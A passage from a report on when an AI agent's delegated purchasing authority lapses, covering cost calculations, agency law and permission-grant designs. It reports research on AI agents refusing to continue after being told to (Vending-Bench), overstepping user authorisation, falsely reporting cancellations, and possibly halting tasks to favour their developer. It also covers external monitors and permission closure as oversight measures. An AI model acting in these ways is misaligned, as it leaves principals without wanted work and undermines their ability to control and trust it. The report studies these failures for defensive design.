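Let p be the probability that the owner's assent is gone. Continuing does harm L only if assent is gone, so its expected harm is pL, while stopping does harm D only if assent remains, for an expected harm of (1−p)D. Asking does harm c in either case, as long as the owner answers promptly and correctly.

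Suppose the 25 laptops come engraved with the firm's name and the supplier won't take them back, so an unwanted order would lose the firm £20,000 (L). Leaving the new staff temporarily without computers would cost £2,000 (D), and asking costs £50 (c). Asking is cheaper than continuing when p, the probability that the order is unwanted, is above c/L, or 0.25%, and cheaper than stopping when p is below 1 − c/D, or 97.5%. If p is 30%, the expected cost is £6,000 for continuing, £1,400 for stopping and £50 for asking.

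If the agent can't reach the owner, it has to choose between continuing and stopping. Their expected costs are equal when p = D/(L+D), which is 2,000/22,000, or about 9%. If p is higher than that, the agent should stop.

The answer changes if the laptops are a standard model that the supplier will take back for a £100 fee. With a 30% chance of a mistake, continuing has an expected cost of £30, which is less than the cost of asking. The owner's wishes are equally uncertain in both cases, but a mistake in the second costs 1/200 as much. The table also includes the £6,000 loss on resale from the earlier mailbox example.

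| What happens to unwanted laptops | L | Continue without asking below | Stop without asking above | If the owner is out of reach, stop above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm is stuck with them | £20,000 | 0.25% | 97.5% | 9% |
| The firm resells them | £6,000 | 0.8% | 97.5% | 25% |
| The supplier takes them back | £100 | 50% | 97.5% | 95% |

For small purchases, asking may never be worthwhile. Asking is never the cheapest option once its cost, c, exceeds LD/(L+D), where L and D are the costs of the two possible mistakes. For a cable where either mistake would cost £20, that limit is £10, so the agent should not ask if answering would take £50 of the owner's time.

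The agent should ask about the engraved laptops long before its authority lapses, because § 8.08 requires an agent to act with ordinary care and the agent also has a duty to inform the principal. A 1% or even 30% chance that the owner would refuse does not end that authority, since nobody could conclude from those odds that they would.

### Where the calculation misleads

An owner who is travelling may not answer promptly. Let q be the chance of a reply in time, and m the cost of whichever is cheaper, continuing or stopping. Asking then costs c + (1−q)m, because the agent falls back on the cheaper option if no reply comes. That is less than m whenever q is above c/m. For the engraved laptops at 30%, m is £1,400, so the question is worth sending if there is even a 4% chance of a timely answer. (This assumes that waiting for the reply costs nothing, which is reasonable on 12 March and doubtful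 on 20 March.)

The owner may also answer wrongly. An owner who approves every request from a phone in an airport queue gives the agent little information, and the firm still bears nearly the full risk of the order, on top of the time spent on the question. The agent can reduce this risk by putting the bad news in the first line of its message.

No model can estimate p precisely enough to tell 0.2% from 0.3%. In practice, the first row of the table means that the agent should confirm any large order it can't undo, even without bad news. Searching the mailbox costs pence, so the agent should do that first.

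Choosing the option with the lower expected cost can also mean doing something the law forbids. Suppose the laptops are returnable, the owner is out of reach and p is 80%. Continuing has an expected cost of £80 and stopping £400, so the calculation favours placing the order. But an agent that thinks the owner would very probably refuse should conclude that its authority has lapsed, even if the return fee is low. However, an owner who would refuse engraved laptops might agree to returnable ones as a precaution, so p should be lower for the returnable order.

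At 30% with engraved laptops, by contrast, the agent still has authority and a duty under § 8.09 to follow instructions, but the arithmetic favours holding back if the owner can't be reached. On 12 March the agent can hold back without disobeying, because "within three weeks" leaves it free to wait. Once further delay would miss the deadline, a manager who waits risks breaching that duty. The manager's best defence is that an owner who leaves someone in charge of £21,500 expects them to read the instruction sensibly.

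### Stopping without good reason

An AI agent that gives up on a task the principal still wants is also making a mistake. In an early example, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave AI agents $500 and a simulated vending machine to run, and charged them $2 a day. The agents ordered stock by e-mail and directed a second program that filled the machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average result, $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs, but its shortest run collapsed after about 18 simulated days.

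In that run, the model treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived. The second program couldn't find anything to put in the machine, and sales stayed at zero. The model also misread the rules, treating ten days without sales as the condition for ending the business, when the real condition was ten days of unpaid fees. It sent out notices that the business was closing. When the $2 fee kept appearing, it tried to report a financial crime to the FBI. The test program kept sending an automatic message telling the model to continue its mission, and the model refused, at one point replying that "the business is dead", although about $476 of the $500 was left.

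Backlund and Petersson observe that a person could have recovered by waiting for the delivery notice or checking the stock again later. In the calculation's terms, the model treated p as 100% because of one fact it hadn't rechecked. It then ignored a repeated instruction to carry on, which was the best evidence available that the principal still wanted the work done. An AI agent that thinks the Leeds office is gone should reread the landlord's e-mail before acting, and should resume if the owner replies that the plan stands.

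Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old, so the case illustrates a type of error but is weak evidence of how often current models make it. Tests of this kind have also become harder. According to *AutoVend* (2026), Vending-Bench 2 extends the exercise to a simulated year.

Users complain more about AI agents that act without asking than about agents that ask needlessly. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, counts 276 cases (4.2%) in which an agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking, and 81 (1.2%) in which it asked when it should have acted. People are probably quicker to post about a deleted folder than about a pointless question, so the true gap may be smaller.

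### Doing more than the principal asked

To measure overstepping, *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 documented cases in which an AI agent went beyond what its user had authorised, and expands them into 286 test tasks. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as finishing, and one or more actions that the user did not authorise. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and suggests consulting a forum. The agent may read the forum but may not post there from the user's account.

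The test environment leaves the forbidden action technically possible, so only the AI agent's judgement prevents it. The user can always finish the task without it. A simulated user answers the agent's questions, refuses anything outside the instruction and otherwise stays silent.

Zhang and colleagues ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, and the agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. It was 19.1% among runs that completed the task, so completing the task did not indicate that the agent had stayed within its instructions. The overall rate was almost the same at low effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%).

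The researchers built the tasks around known failures and put some pressure on the agent in each, so these figures don't mean that one in five everyday errands goes wrong. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures, such as a vague instruction or an awkward procedure, and in 17.6% when somebody had planted malicious text. One of the ordinary pressures, close to the subject of this report, is an old instruction from the user that has expired but still seems to apply, when the agent could find a fact showing that the situation has changed.

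Agents that asked the user something before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't ask. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, effort and subject area. Asking may have prevented some violations directly, since the simulated user refused every improper proposal. But agents that ask may also be more careful in other ways, and the researchers didn't assign which agents would ask, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap was due to asking itself.

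Asking questions often wasn't enough to prevent unauthorised actions. Claude Sonnet 5 asked before finishing in 45.6% of its runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in only 8.3%, yet they overstepped at similar rates, about 18% and 20%. Part of the reason is that agents often asked too late. In 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both asked a question and took an unauthorised action, every question came after the first unauthorised action. In the laptop example, an agent that asks "Was it right to order these?" on 13 March is reporting a mistake when the £20,000 is already at risk.

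Each run had a limit of five minutes and 35 turns. Zhang and colleagues point out that failures that develop over days or across several sessions might not appear in such short runs. The simulated user was also always available, unlike an owner on a plane.

### What questions cost

An AI agent could avoid nearly all unauthorised action by asking before every step, but then the owner would save little effort by delegating the task. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) measures this trade-off by counting necessary and unnecessary questions separately.

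In each task, an AI agent books or buys something for a simulated user on a simulated website. The user gives the agent standing instructions, for example to choose the cheapest option that meets the requirements and to ask before sharing two particular personal details. A question is necessary if the user's preference is still open, if the website requires one of those two details, or if the price is above the amount the agent may approve alone. Any other question counts as a burden on the user.

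Liu first tested simple programs that follow fixed rules. One asked only the necessary questions and succeeded in every task. Another asked before every step and also succeeded every time, but asked an average of 2.12 unnecessary questions per task. A third never asked anything and succeeded in 51% of tasks. So some of the tasks require questions, and a program can complete them all without asking unnecessary ones.

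The 17 language models did much worse than the careful program, with success rates from 2% to 82%. The more successful ones generally asked fewer unnecessary questions.

| Model | Tasks completed as the user wished | Unnecessary questions per task | Share of necessary questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 82% | 0.03 | 82% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 53% | 0.17 | 70% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 33% | 2.44 | 66% |
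| Qwen3.5-2B | 12% | 2.84 | 23% |

Part of this pattern comes from the smallest models getting stuck in loops. About two thirds of Qwen3.5-2B's unnecessary questions repeated one it had already asked in the same task. The pattern was weaker but still present when Liu counted only distinct questions. The remaining pattern suggests that a better AI agent could make fewer unwanted purchases and also interrupt the owner less, because both depend on recognising which decisions belong to the owner.

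The models often failed to ask even when the user had told them to. In one version of the tasks, the agent's memory included a note that the user wasn't sure about a requirement and wanted the agent to ask before booking. The agents asked in only 46% of those tasks. Changing the prompt didn't help much. On the two models Liu tried, an instruction to ask when unsure raised success by three or four percentage points, which could be chance, and an instruction not to bother the user lowered it by four.

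All 17 models have open weights, and the strongest commercial models might do better. More importantly, the simulated user always answers correctly and never gets tired. A real owner will give the tenth question of the day less attention than the first, so each unnecessary question makes the answers to the necessary ones less reliable. In the calculation above, c rises with every question and the assumption of a correct answer gets weaker. The agent should therefore ask only about purchases that matter and combine questions that can wait. On 12 March, one message can cover the failed inspection and the delivery address.

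### How often to reconsider the plan

An AI agent has to decide when to make the calculation. If it does so only at the start, it will miss the news from Leeds, but repeating the calculation before every small step would slow the work. Researchers studied this problem long before language models existed.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, simulated a simple software agent in a simplified version of Tileworld, a grid where the agent tries to reach targets that appear and disappear. They compared bold agents, which finished their current plan before making another, with cautious agents, which reconsidered their plan at every opportunity. Reconsidering took time, during which the grid could change. Bold agents did well when the grid changed slowly, because they wasted little time reconsidering plans that were still good. When it changed quickly,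 cautious agents tended to do better, because bold agents kept heading for targets that had already disappeared.

Ideally, an agent would reconsider only when that would change its plan, but it can't know this beforehand. It can instead decide how often to reconsider based on how quickly its circumstances change. The AI agents that translated Bun were altering one another's files within minutes, so each needed to check the files again before almost every edit. A firm's plans for an office may not change for weeks, so an AI agent could compare a hundred laptop specifications without asking whether the Leeds office is still opening.

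The 1991 experiments are less useful for judging how serious a mistake is. A simulated agent that chased a vanished target lost some time and went on to the next one, but an owner left with 25 unwanted engraved laptops loses more. For a purchasing agent, the amount at stake is at least as good a reason to reconsider as the time since the last check. This favours checking before each order and before each commitment becomes binding.

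### Does the rule license disobedience?

A principal might reasonably worry about an AI agent that can declare an instruction out of date, because the agent could drop any task it had been trained to avoid and claim that the principal no longer wanted it done.

The main safeguard is that lapse only takes authority away. If an agent concludes that the owner would no longer buy laptops for Leeds, it may not buy them, but it gains no permission to use the money for something else. Sending the 15 existing laptops to Manchester would need separate authority. If the agent wrongly concludes that its authority has lapsed, the owner is therefore left with an unfinished task and a message, which is usually easier to put right than an unwanted purchase.

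For the same reason, the rule can't release an agent from a prohibition or an order to stop. Summer Yue told OpenClaw to suggest deletions and do nothing until she said so. If the agent later decided that she would now be glad to have the old mail deleted, § 3.09(2) would not permit the deletion, because that section only ends authority and she had never given any authority to delete.

An agent that relies on lapse also differs from a disobedient one because it is guessing what an absent principal wants, while a disobedient agent knows and does otherwise. It therefore has to give up its guess once the principal answers. If the owner hears about the lease and writes "buy them anyway", the agent has new authority to buy, and the decision is no longer the agent's. The vending-machine model kept refusing after being told to continue, so lapse could not justify its refusal.

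These answers don't fully remove the worry, because an AI agent can do harm by choosing what to stop. Suppose the owner tells it to move the firm's accounts to software made by a rival of the agent's developer. An agent that kept finding reasons why the owner must have changed their mind would never exceed its authority, but it would still put its developer's interests ahead of the firm's. A human manager who did this would breach the duties of loyalty and of following instructions. With an AI agent, the firm would need a record of each halt and the evidence for it, so that it could notice if the agent halted this kind of task more often than others.

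Current evidence gives more reason to worry about AI agents that do too much than about agents that do too little. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the agents completed 92.2% of tasks and overstepped in about a fifth of them. A rule that can only reduce what an agent may do works against the more common error, but a developer who trained for it too hard could produce agents that give up easily.

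### When stopping does harm

Stopping is a poor default for some tasks. Suppose an AI agent is moving a firm's customer records to a new system and learns halfway through that the owner may have cancelled the project. If it stops there, the records will be split between the two systems, and staff may bill some customers twice. Suppose this would cost £20,000 if the project is still wanted, while finishing an unwanted move would cost £2,000 to reverse. If the agent can't reach the owner, it should stop immediately only if the probability that the project has been cancelled is above 91%.

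The agent could also complete the current batch, or put the moved records back, and then wait, rather than finish the whole job or abandon it. Section 3.09(2) appears to apply to one action at a time, so an agent may lose its authority to start new work but keep its authority to leave the existing work in a safe state. An owner who no longer wants the new system would still want the firm's customer records to be usable.

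For the laptops, return to the version in which the landlord cancels the lease on 12 March. The AI agent has 15 laptops on order and a reservation for 25 more that becomes an order at midnight. An orderly halt might go like this:

1. The agent cancels any orders it has scheduled and places no new ones.
2. It looks for anything that will happen without further action on its part, and finds the reservation. It asks the supplier to extend the reservation free of charge, which keeps the owner's choice open. If the supplier refuses, the agent cancels it before midnight.
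3. It asks the carrier to hold the 15 laptops, so that nobody leaves £12,900 of equipment outside an empty building.
4. It records what it has ordered, what is still pending, which dates matter and why it stopped. A later run with an empty context window can then pick up from there.
5. It writes to the owner.

The agent needs to check that the second step worked. Liu also tested whether AI agents could cancel a subscription when the website put obstacles in the way, such as a discount offer or an exit survey. The subscription was still running at the end of 440 attempts, and in 184 of those the agent told the user it had cancelled the subscription. One very small model made 108 of the false reports, but six other models made the same mistake. An AI agent that halts a purchase should therefore look for the supplier's confirmation before telling the owner that nothing more will arrive.

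The message to the owner can be brief: "The landlord has cancelled the Leeds lease. Fifteen laptops are already on order. I am holding 25 more until 16 March and will let them go unless you tell me to buy them." The news comes first, and a busy owner could reply in one word.

The default also matters. "I will buy them unless I hear from you" would treat silence as assent even if the recipient hasn't read the message, and silence alone doesn't manifest assent. The version above is safe to send because the agent buys nothing if no reply comes. The German rule in § 665 follows much the same order.

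### What Anthropic tells its models

A developer's written guidance affects how a model balances these mistakes. The most detailed public example is *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training and describes as the final authority on how it wants Claude to behave. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* dates its publication to 21 January 2026.

The document treats both errors as serious. It says unhelpfulness is "never trivially" safe, and that checking in more than necessary on simple tasks makes Claude annoying and less useful. It also tells Claude to ask for clarification when an instruction is genuinely ambiguous, and to avoid actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even on request. This reasoning is close to that behind the table above, but it describes L and D in words.

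Anthropic wants Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to consider the goal behind them. If a user asks it to fix one bug and it notices another, it should point out the second without necessarily fixing it. In the Leeds case, Claude would similarly report the cancelled lease and let the firm decide where the laptops go. The constitution also says that instructions inside an e-mail are information, not commands, so the landlord has no authority to direct Claude.

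One passage describes pausing as a "null action" that is rarely harmful, but it concerns requests from Anthropic itself to pause Claude or stop what it is doing. Anthropic wants Claude to comply with such requests and to express any disagreement openly instead of resisting. The passage doesn't mean that an AI agent should stop whenever it has doubts, which would be a bad general rule, as the half-moved customer records show.

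The constitution says that Claude should be open about declining part of a task, although it need not always give its reasons. The reasons matter more than usual when the task may no longer serve its purpose, because an owner who learns only that the agent has stopped buying can't tell whether to find another building or correct a misunderstanding.

Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that Claude's behaviour may fall short of it, and the test results above support that. Claude Sonnet 5 consulted the user more often than the other three models but still overstepped in nearly a fifth of its runs. Anthropic also says it will probably give more detailed guidance on long tasks that Claude carries out with greater autonomy. Even detailed guidance could not include the figures for a particular errand, since only the owner knows whether a week without laptops in Leeds would cost the firm £200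 or £20,000.

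## Writing the end of authority into the grant

The owner can put some of this knowledge into the grant that lets the AI agent use the firm's ordering account. The grant can include both a spending limit and terms for when the permission ends. A program can then check those terms before each order, regardless of how the model interprets the landlord's e-mail.

That program has to run outside the model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) draws on 89 sources to argue that a model's decision to use a tool is only a proposal, which an enforcement point must intercept and either allow or refuse before it reaches the tool. A human manager's authority can also end on agreed terms, under § 3.09(1), but the manager has to remember them, whereas an ordering system can refuse any order placed after the agent's authority ends.

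### Six ways to end a permission

| Device | What the grant records | What the system checks | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | A date and time | The clock, at each use | The system refuses the action, and the agent needs a new grant |
| Task-bound permission | The task and the event that completes it | Whether that event has happened | The system withdraws the permission |
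| Limit on uses | A number of actions or a sum of money | A running count | The system refuses the next use |
| Condition that must still hold | A fact and where to look it up | The current entry at that source | The system holds the action until the fact is true again or the principal decides |
| Re-approval point | The actions or dates that need a fresh approval | Whether the principal has approved this action as it now stands | The action waits, and no reply counts as a refusal |
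| Cancelling event | The event and who may report it | Whether a report has arrived | The grant ends, and later uses fail |

An expiry date takes almost no effort to apply because it needs only a clock, but it stays the same whatever happens before then. A condition depends on a source that somebody keeps up to date.

Either a condition or a cancelling event can cover a change such as the end of the lease. If the grant relies on a cancelling event and the report of it gets lost, the permission stays in force. With a condition, the system looks up the lease, so it can detect when it gets no answer and hold the order.

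A price limit can also work as a condition. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who has authorised a fare of up to $100 and an airline that quotes $80. If the quote rises to $120, the system marks the payment based on the old quote as out of date, recalculates it and asks the user to raise the limit before booking anything.

### Permissions that outlast the task or run out during it

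Surapani and colleagues use the term "authorisation decay" for authority that was valid at one point and becomes stale, excessive or unclear as the work goes on. An AI agent often proves its permission with a token, a string of characters that the ordering system accepts until a set time. Suppose the token for the laptops works until 31 March and the agent buys the last laptop on 18 March. Any program that holds the token can still order computers for another 13 days, even though the job is over.

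Suppose the token expires on 10 March, with 15 laptops bought and 25 to go. While travelling, the owner gets a request to renew access to the ordering account. The request need not mention Leeds, so the owner may restore the agent's access without thinking about the office.

A later expiry date makes the first problem worse, and an earlier one makes the second more likely. Surapani and colleagues therefore want the system to track the task's lifetime as well as the token's. It should also track when the user gave approval, how many actions the agent has taken and whether anybody has revoked the permission, because a request that was proper as the first step of a task may be improper as the fiftieth.

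### Closing a permission when its job is done

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes Portico, a monitor for programming agents that ties each temporary permission to one part of a task. A written contract lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later and which events end each permission. In the main example, the agent has to add an optional timeout (a limit on how long a program waits) to api.py and carry it through to serialization.py.

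1. The agent starts with access to api.py, its test file and the command that runs the tests.
2. It tries to read some notes on packaging. The contract forbids this, so Portico refuses.
3. It requests access to serialization.py. The contract makes that file available on request, so Portico issues handles for reading and writing it. A handle is a reference that works only while the permission is open.
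4. The agent reads and edits the file through the handles.
5. The tests pass. Portico closes the permission and removes the handles from the actions it offers the agent.
6. The agent tries an old handle and Portico refuses. It tries the packaging notes again, with the same result.

After step 5, the agent's context may still contain the file's name and contents, but the agent can no longer change the file without a new permission.

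The model can't prolong a permission by writing that it has more to do. Portico accepts a test result only if Portico launched the test, and it accepts other closing events only from trusted software or an authenticated person. If the model writes that it has completed the subtask, Portico logs the statement but does not act on it. For the laptops, the closing event would be the suppliers' confirmation of the fortieth machine, since the agent's note that it has finished could be wrong.

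To measure the effect of closure, Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that issued the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both versions completed all ten runs of one test without straying outside the contract. When the agent later tried to reuse a permission, Portico blocked it in every run and the other version allowed it in every run. In six scripted attempts to write to a file after closure, Portico blocked all six and the other version blocked none. The results were the same in six more cases with a live model that received planted text urging it to reuse the permission.

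A system that withdraws permissions will refuse their later use, so these results mainly confirm that the program works as designed. The drop in completed tasks is more informative. On a set of tasks that often needed extra files, Portico's agents finished 161 of 185 runs, against 180 for agents with a fixed list of permitted tools. Agents that had only their starting permissions and no way to request more finished 21%. In a supplementary test on real code projects, agents succeeded in 31 of 42 runs with closure and all 42 without it. Some contracts had closed a permission too early or offered no way to reopen it, and some models didn't ask for a new one.

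So about a quarter of the tasks in that last test remained unfinished, for much the same reason that a purchase does when its token expires on 10 March. An owner who specifies which events end a grant also needs to specify how to restore it.

### Changes in the agent

Before leaving, the owner decided to trust a particular AI agent with a certain model, memory and set of tools. Three weeks later, the provider may have replaced the model, or the agent may have handed part of the work to another program. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a grant that deals with such changes by fixing three things at the start.

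The grant first sets a ceiling, which is the most the agent could ever do under it. For the laptops, the ceiling might be 40 machines at up to £900 each. The grant also sets the agent's authority on the first day, which may be much less, such as permission to order 15 laptops. Finally, a transition envelope lists the kinds of change that the grant can survive.

If B is the ceiling and P′ is the authority that the system proposes to give the agent at a certain moment, the agent's active authority is

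P = P′ ∩ B,

which means that the agent gets only what is in both. If the system proposes laptops and a printer, the agent gets the laptops. The system can narrow the authority at any time. It can widen it only below the ceiling, and only on evidence that the grant specifies, such as a correct first delivery. However well the agent performs, it needs a new grant from the owner to buy a forty-first laptop.

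Evidence of delivery should come from someone other than the AI agent, such as the carrier. If the agent writes its own delivery report, it can help to widen its own authority, and the only firm protection left is the ceiling.

The transition envelope works separately from the ceiling. Suppose the owner's grant can survive compaction and new notes but not a change of model, and the provider switches models on 9 March. The monitor suspends the grant before the next order, even if that order is for a single laptop at £860. Zhang and Zhang list six areas where a change may matter:

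- the model, its instructions and its memory
- its tools and other capabilities
- delegation to other programs
- the phase of the task, such as the move from collecting quotations to placing orders
- outside content that becomes a lasting influence on the agent
- the safeguards themselves

New tools are probably the easiest of these for a user to miss. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which a user lets an assistant read files and search the web. Six months later, an update adds a tool that sends e-mail and another that tracks behaviour. The prototype compares each tool with a record of the categories the user accepted, and keeps the new ones off until the user approves them. Without that check, both new tools would work as soon as the update arrived.

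An envelope can also be too strict. If the grant depended on the agent's exact state, a single compaction would suspend it. Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent can't exceed the ceiling if the monitor observes every relevant action, never underestimates its effects, and stays outside the agent's control. They haven't measured how often a sensible envelope would interrupt useful work.

The landlord's cancellation falls into none of the six areas. The model, its tools and its safeguards are the same on 12 March as they were the day before, and the task is still at the ordering stage.

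### Changes outside the agent

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) deals with this kind of change by recording what each permission depends on. Suppose somebody has tested a trading agent in calm markets. If the market becomes volatile, the test results are still genuine but no longer apply, so the authority based on them should shrink.

Shajari tried this on a simulated trading system. The principal had set a ceiling of $30,000 per order, and the policy in force allowed the agent to place live orders of up to $10,000. The test then changed only the state of the market. The system cut the limit to $1,000, ended live trading and allowed the agent only to propose practice orders for a person to approve. When the market returned to normal, the system restored the earlier authority.

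Another test applied a more tolerant policy to the same market facts, and the agent could still trade live, with a limit of $5,000. The principal's policy determined how much those facts mattered. A change in a dashboard's colour theme had no effect because no permission depended on it.

The system also numbers each version of the agent's authority. In one test, it approved an order under version 1, then a change outside the agent produced version 2. When the agent tried to use the old approval, the system rejected the order before it reached the simulated broker. Shajari relates this to a warning from OWASP, which publishes security guidance, about a purchasing agent that keeps using an old approval after its user has lowered the spending limit.

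For the laptops, the recorded dependency would be the lease. The owner could also settle in advance whether authority returns when the landlord reinstates the lease two days later, which the wording of § 3.09(2) leaves in doubt. In Shajari's system authority does return, but an order approved under the first version would need new approval.

The tests covered one simulated setting and a handful of cases, and they stopped at a local checkpoint. An order already sent to a real broker would need something like the fence Zhu and Wang propose. More importantly, the system reacts only to dependencies that somebody has declared. If nobody had linked the lease to the laptops, it would have treated the cancellation as irrelevant, just as it did the dashboard's colours.

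### Approval fatigue

Requiring re-approval at every step may remove the protection it was meant to give. Surapani and colleagues warn that people who face too many requests start approving them mechanically or choose a broad "remember my approval" option, though they don't measure this effect.

Suppose the AI agent asks the owner about three orders, one of which is a mistake, and the owner reads each request carefully 95% of the time. The harness then starts asking about 27 routine steps too, so the owner answers ten times as many questions but reads each one carefully only 40% of the time. The chance that the owner catches the bad order falls from 95% to 40%.

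A program can do much of the checking instead. If it looks up the lease before each order, the owner hears about the lease only when something is wrong. Re-approval points, like other questions to the owner, are best kept for when the agent is about to spend money.

When part of an instruction changes, the system can ask about that part alone. Wang and colleagues describe a booking for two passengers in which the user changes one passenger's travel date. Their system cancels the approvals that depended on the old date and keeps the approvals for the other passenger. If the new flight costs too much, the system asks only about that flight. In tests with three models on airline and retail tasks, the method improved the safety of the agents' actions and the share of tasks they completed.

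Some products let software approve actions. Kochar and colleagues examined the documentation of 30 AI products in October 2026 and report that Claude Code now starts interactive sessions in a mode where a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, approves them in place of the user. A classifier doesn't get tired, but it can only predict what the owner would approve. Users may also find it hard to learn a product's default behavior, since only 40% of the privacy-related settings and actions in the audit had a stated default.

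### A grant for the Leeds laptops

The owner could replace the single line of 2 March with this grant:

1. **Task.** Buy up to 40 laptops for the new Leeds office.
2. **Money.** Spend no more than £900 on any one laptop and £36,000 in total. The £900 is a limit on each machine, not an average.
3. **Expiry.** This permission ends at 18:00 on 23 March, or when suppliers have confirmed 40 laptops if that is sooner.
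4. **Condition.** The Leeds lease must be in force. Before each order, the purchasing system checks the lease entry in the property file, which the office manager maintains. Any message from the landlord stops new orders until the office manager has read it.
5. **Re-approval.** The owner or the finance director must approve any order that the supplier won't take back. The approval covers that order at that price and expires after 48 hours. No reply means no.
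6. **If a check fails.** The agent places no orders. It may extend or cancel reservations, and it must write to the owner and the office manager, either of whom can let it resume within these terms.
7. **Other reasons to stop.** These terms are not a complete list.

When the landlord's e-mail arrives on 12 March, term 4 stops new orders before the model reads it. The system needs only the sender's address, so it doesn't matter that the agent was searching for a supplier's name. The second half of the term matters because the office manager might take days to update the property file, and until then its entry would still show the lease as in force.

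Term 2 settles the argument over the £915 laptop. Term 5 resembles another prototype by Kochar and colleagues, a booking agent that must ask before it buys a non-refundable ticket unless the user has chosen otherwise. The terms include the finance director because the owner may be unreachable, for example on a plane. Term 6 allows the agent to leave things in order after its authority to buy has ended.

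The grant will sometimes stop a purchase that the owner still wants. A message from the landlord about parking would hold up an order until the office manager had read it. If the landlord moved the firm to the floor above under a new lease, the old lease would end and the condition would fail, even though the new staff still needed their laptops.

### The merger

On 10 March the firm agrees to merge with a competitor that has 60 nearly new laptops in storage. The Leeds office is still opening. An e-mail about the merger, with a list of the competitor's equipment, reaches the mailbox the AI agent uses.

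Every written check passes. The lease is in force, the laptops cost £860 each, the supplier accepts returns and 23 March is nearly two weeks away. The purchasing system would let the agent order another 25 laptops for £21,500.

A purchasing manager who had read the e-mail should probably wait. The firm will soon have more spare laptops than it needs, and an owner who knew that would be unlikely to agree to buy more before asking whether Leeds could use the spares. Under § 3.09(2), the manager's authority to place the order would have lapsed. The answer would be less clear if the merger weren't due to complete until the autumn, since the Leeds staff need computers in March.

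The owner could have added a condition that the firm has no other source of laptops, but that condition is easy to think of only after the merger. The next change might be a decision to let staff use their own computers.

A broader condition, such as "the firm still needs the laptops", would cover more of these cases, including the merger, the staff's own computers and the cancelled lease. But no file records whether the firm still needs them, so a person or a model has to judge. "The owner would still want this order" is broader still, and more or less restates § 3.09(2).

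### Fixed rules and the open standard

Fixed terms make the outcome easier to predict. As long as every order goes through the purchasing system, the owner can get on the plane knowing that the AI agent can't spend more than £36,000 or order anything after 23 March. Testing a model's judgement can't provide the same assurance, because even a model that nearly always stops correctly will sometimes place a bad order.

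They are also easier to audit. Portico records each decision and its reason, and a purchasing system could do the same. A year later, an auditor could look up whether the lease entry read "in force" at 14:00 on 12 March. To apply § 3.09(2), the auditor would have to find out what the agent had read and decide what a reasonable agent would have concluded from it, and two auditors might disagree.

The open standard works better when the owner failed to foresee something. It can also account for degree, whereas the lease condition treats a move upstairs the same as the loss of the whole office, and it spares the owner the work of drafting. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long contracts take to write or whether two people would write the same one. Spending half an hour on a grant is reasonable for a £36,000 purchase but not for a £20 cable. A firm that often buys equipment could reuse most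 of the terms.

The owner can combine fixed terms with the agent's judgement. The system can require every order to pass all the fixed checks, and also require the AI agent to stop if it concludes that the owner would no longer agree. The agent's judgement can then block an order that the terms allow, but it can't approve one that they forbid. An agent that misreads the merger e-mail may buy unwanted laptops, but it still can't pay more than £900 for each one.

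This combination produces more unnecessary stops than either method alone, because either can halt the purchase. It also depends on term 7, without which a model could treat a detailed list of endings as complete and the merger as irrelevant. A lawyer might make the same argument for a human manager, but it would not be very strong, because § 3.09 lists agreed endings and changed circumstances separately.

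If the merger is confidential and no email in the mailbox mentions it, the AI agent will order the 25 laptops under either approach, and a human manager could do the same.
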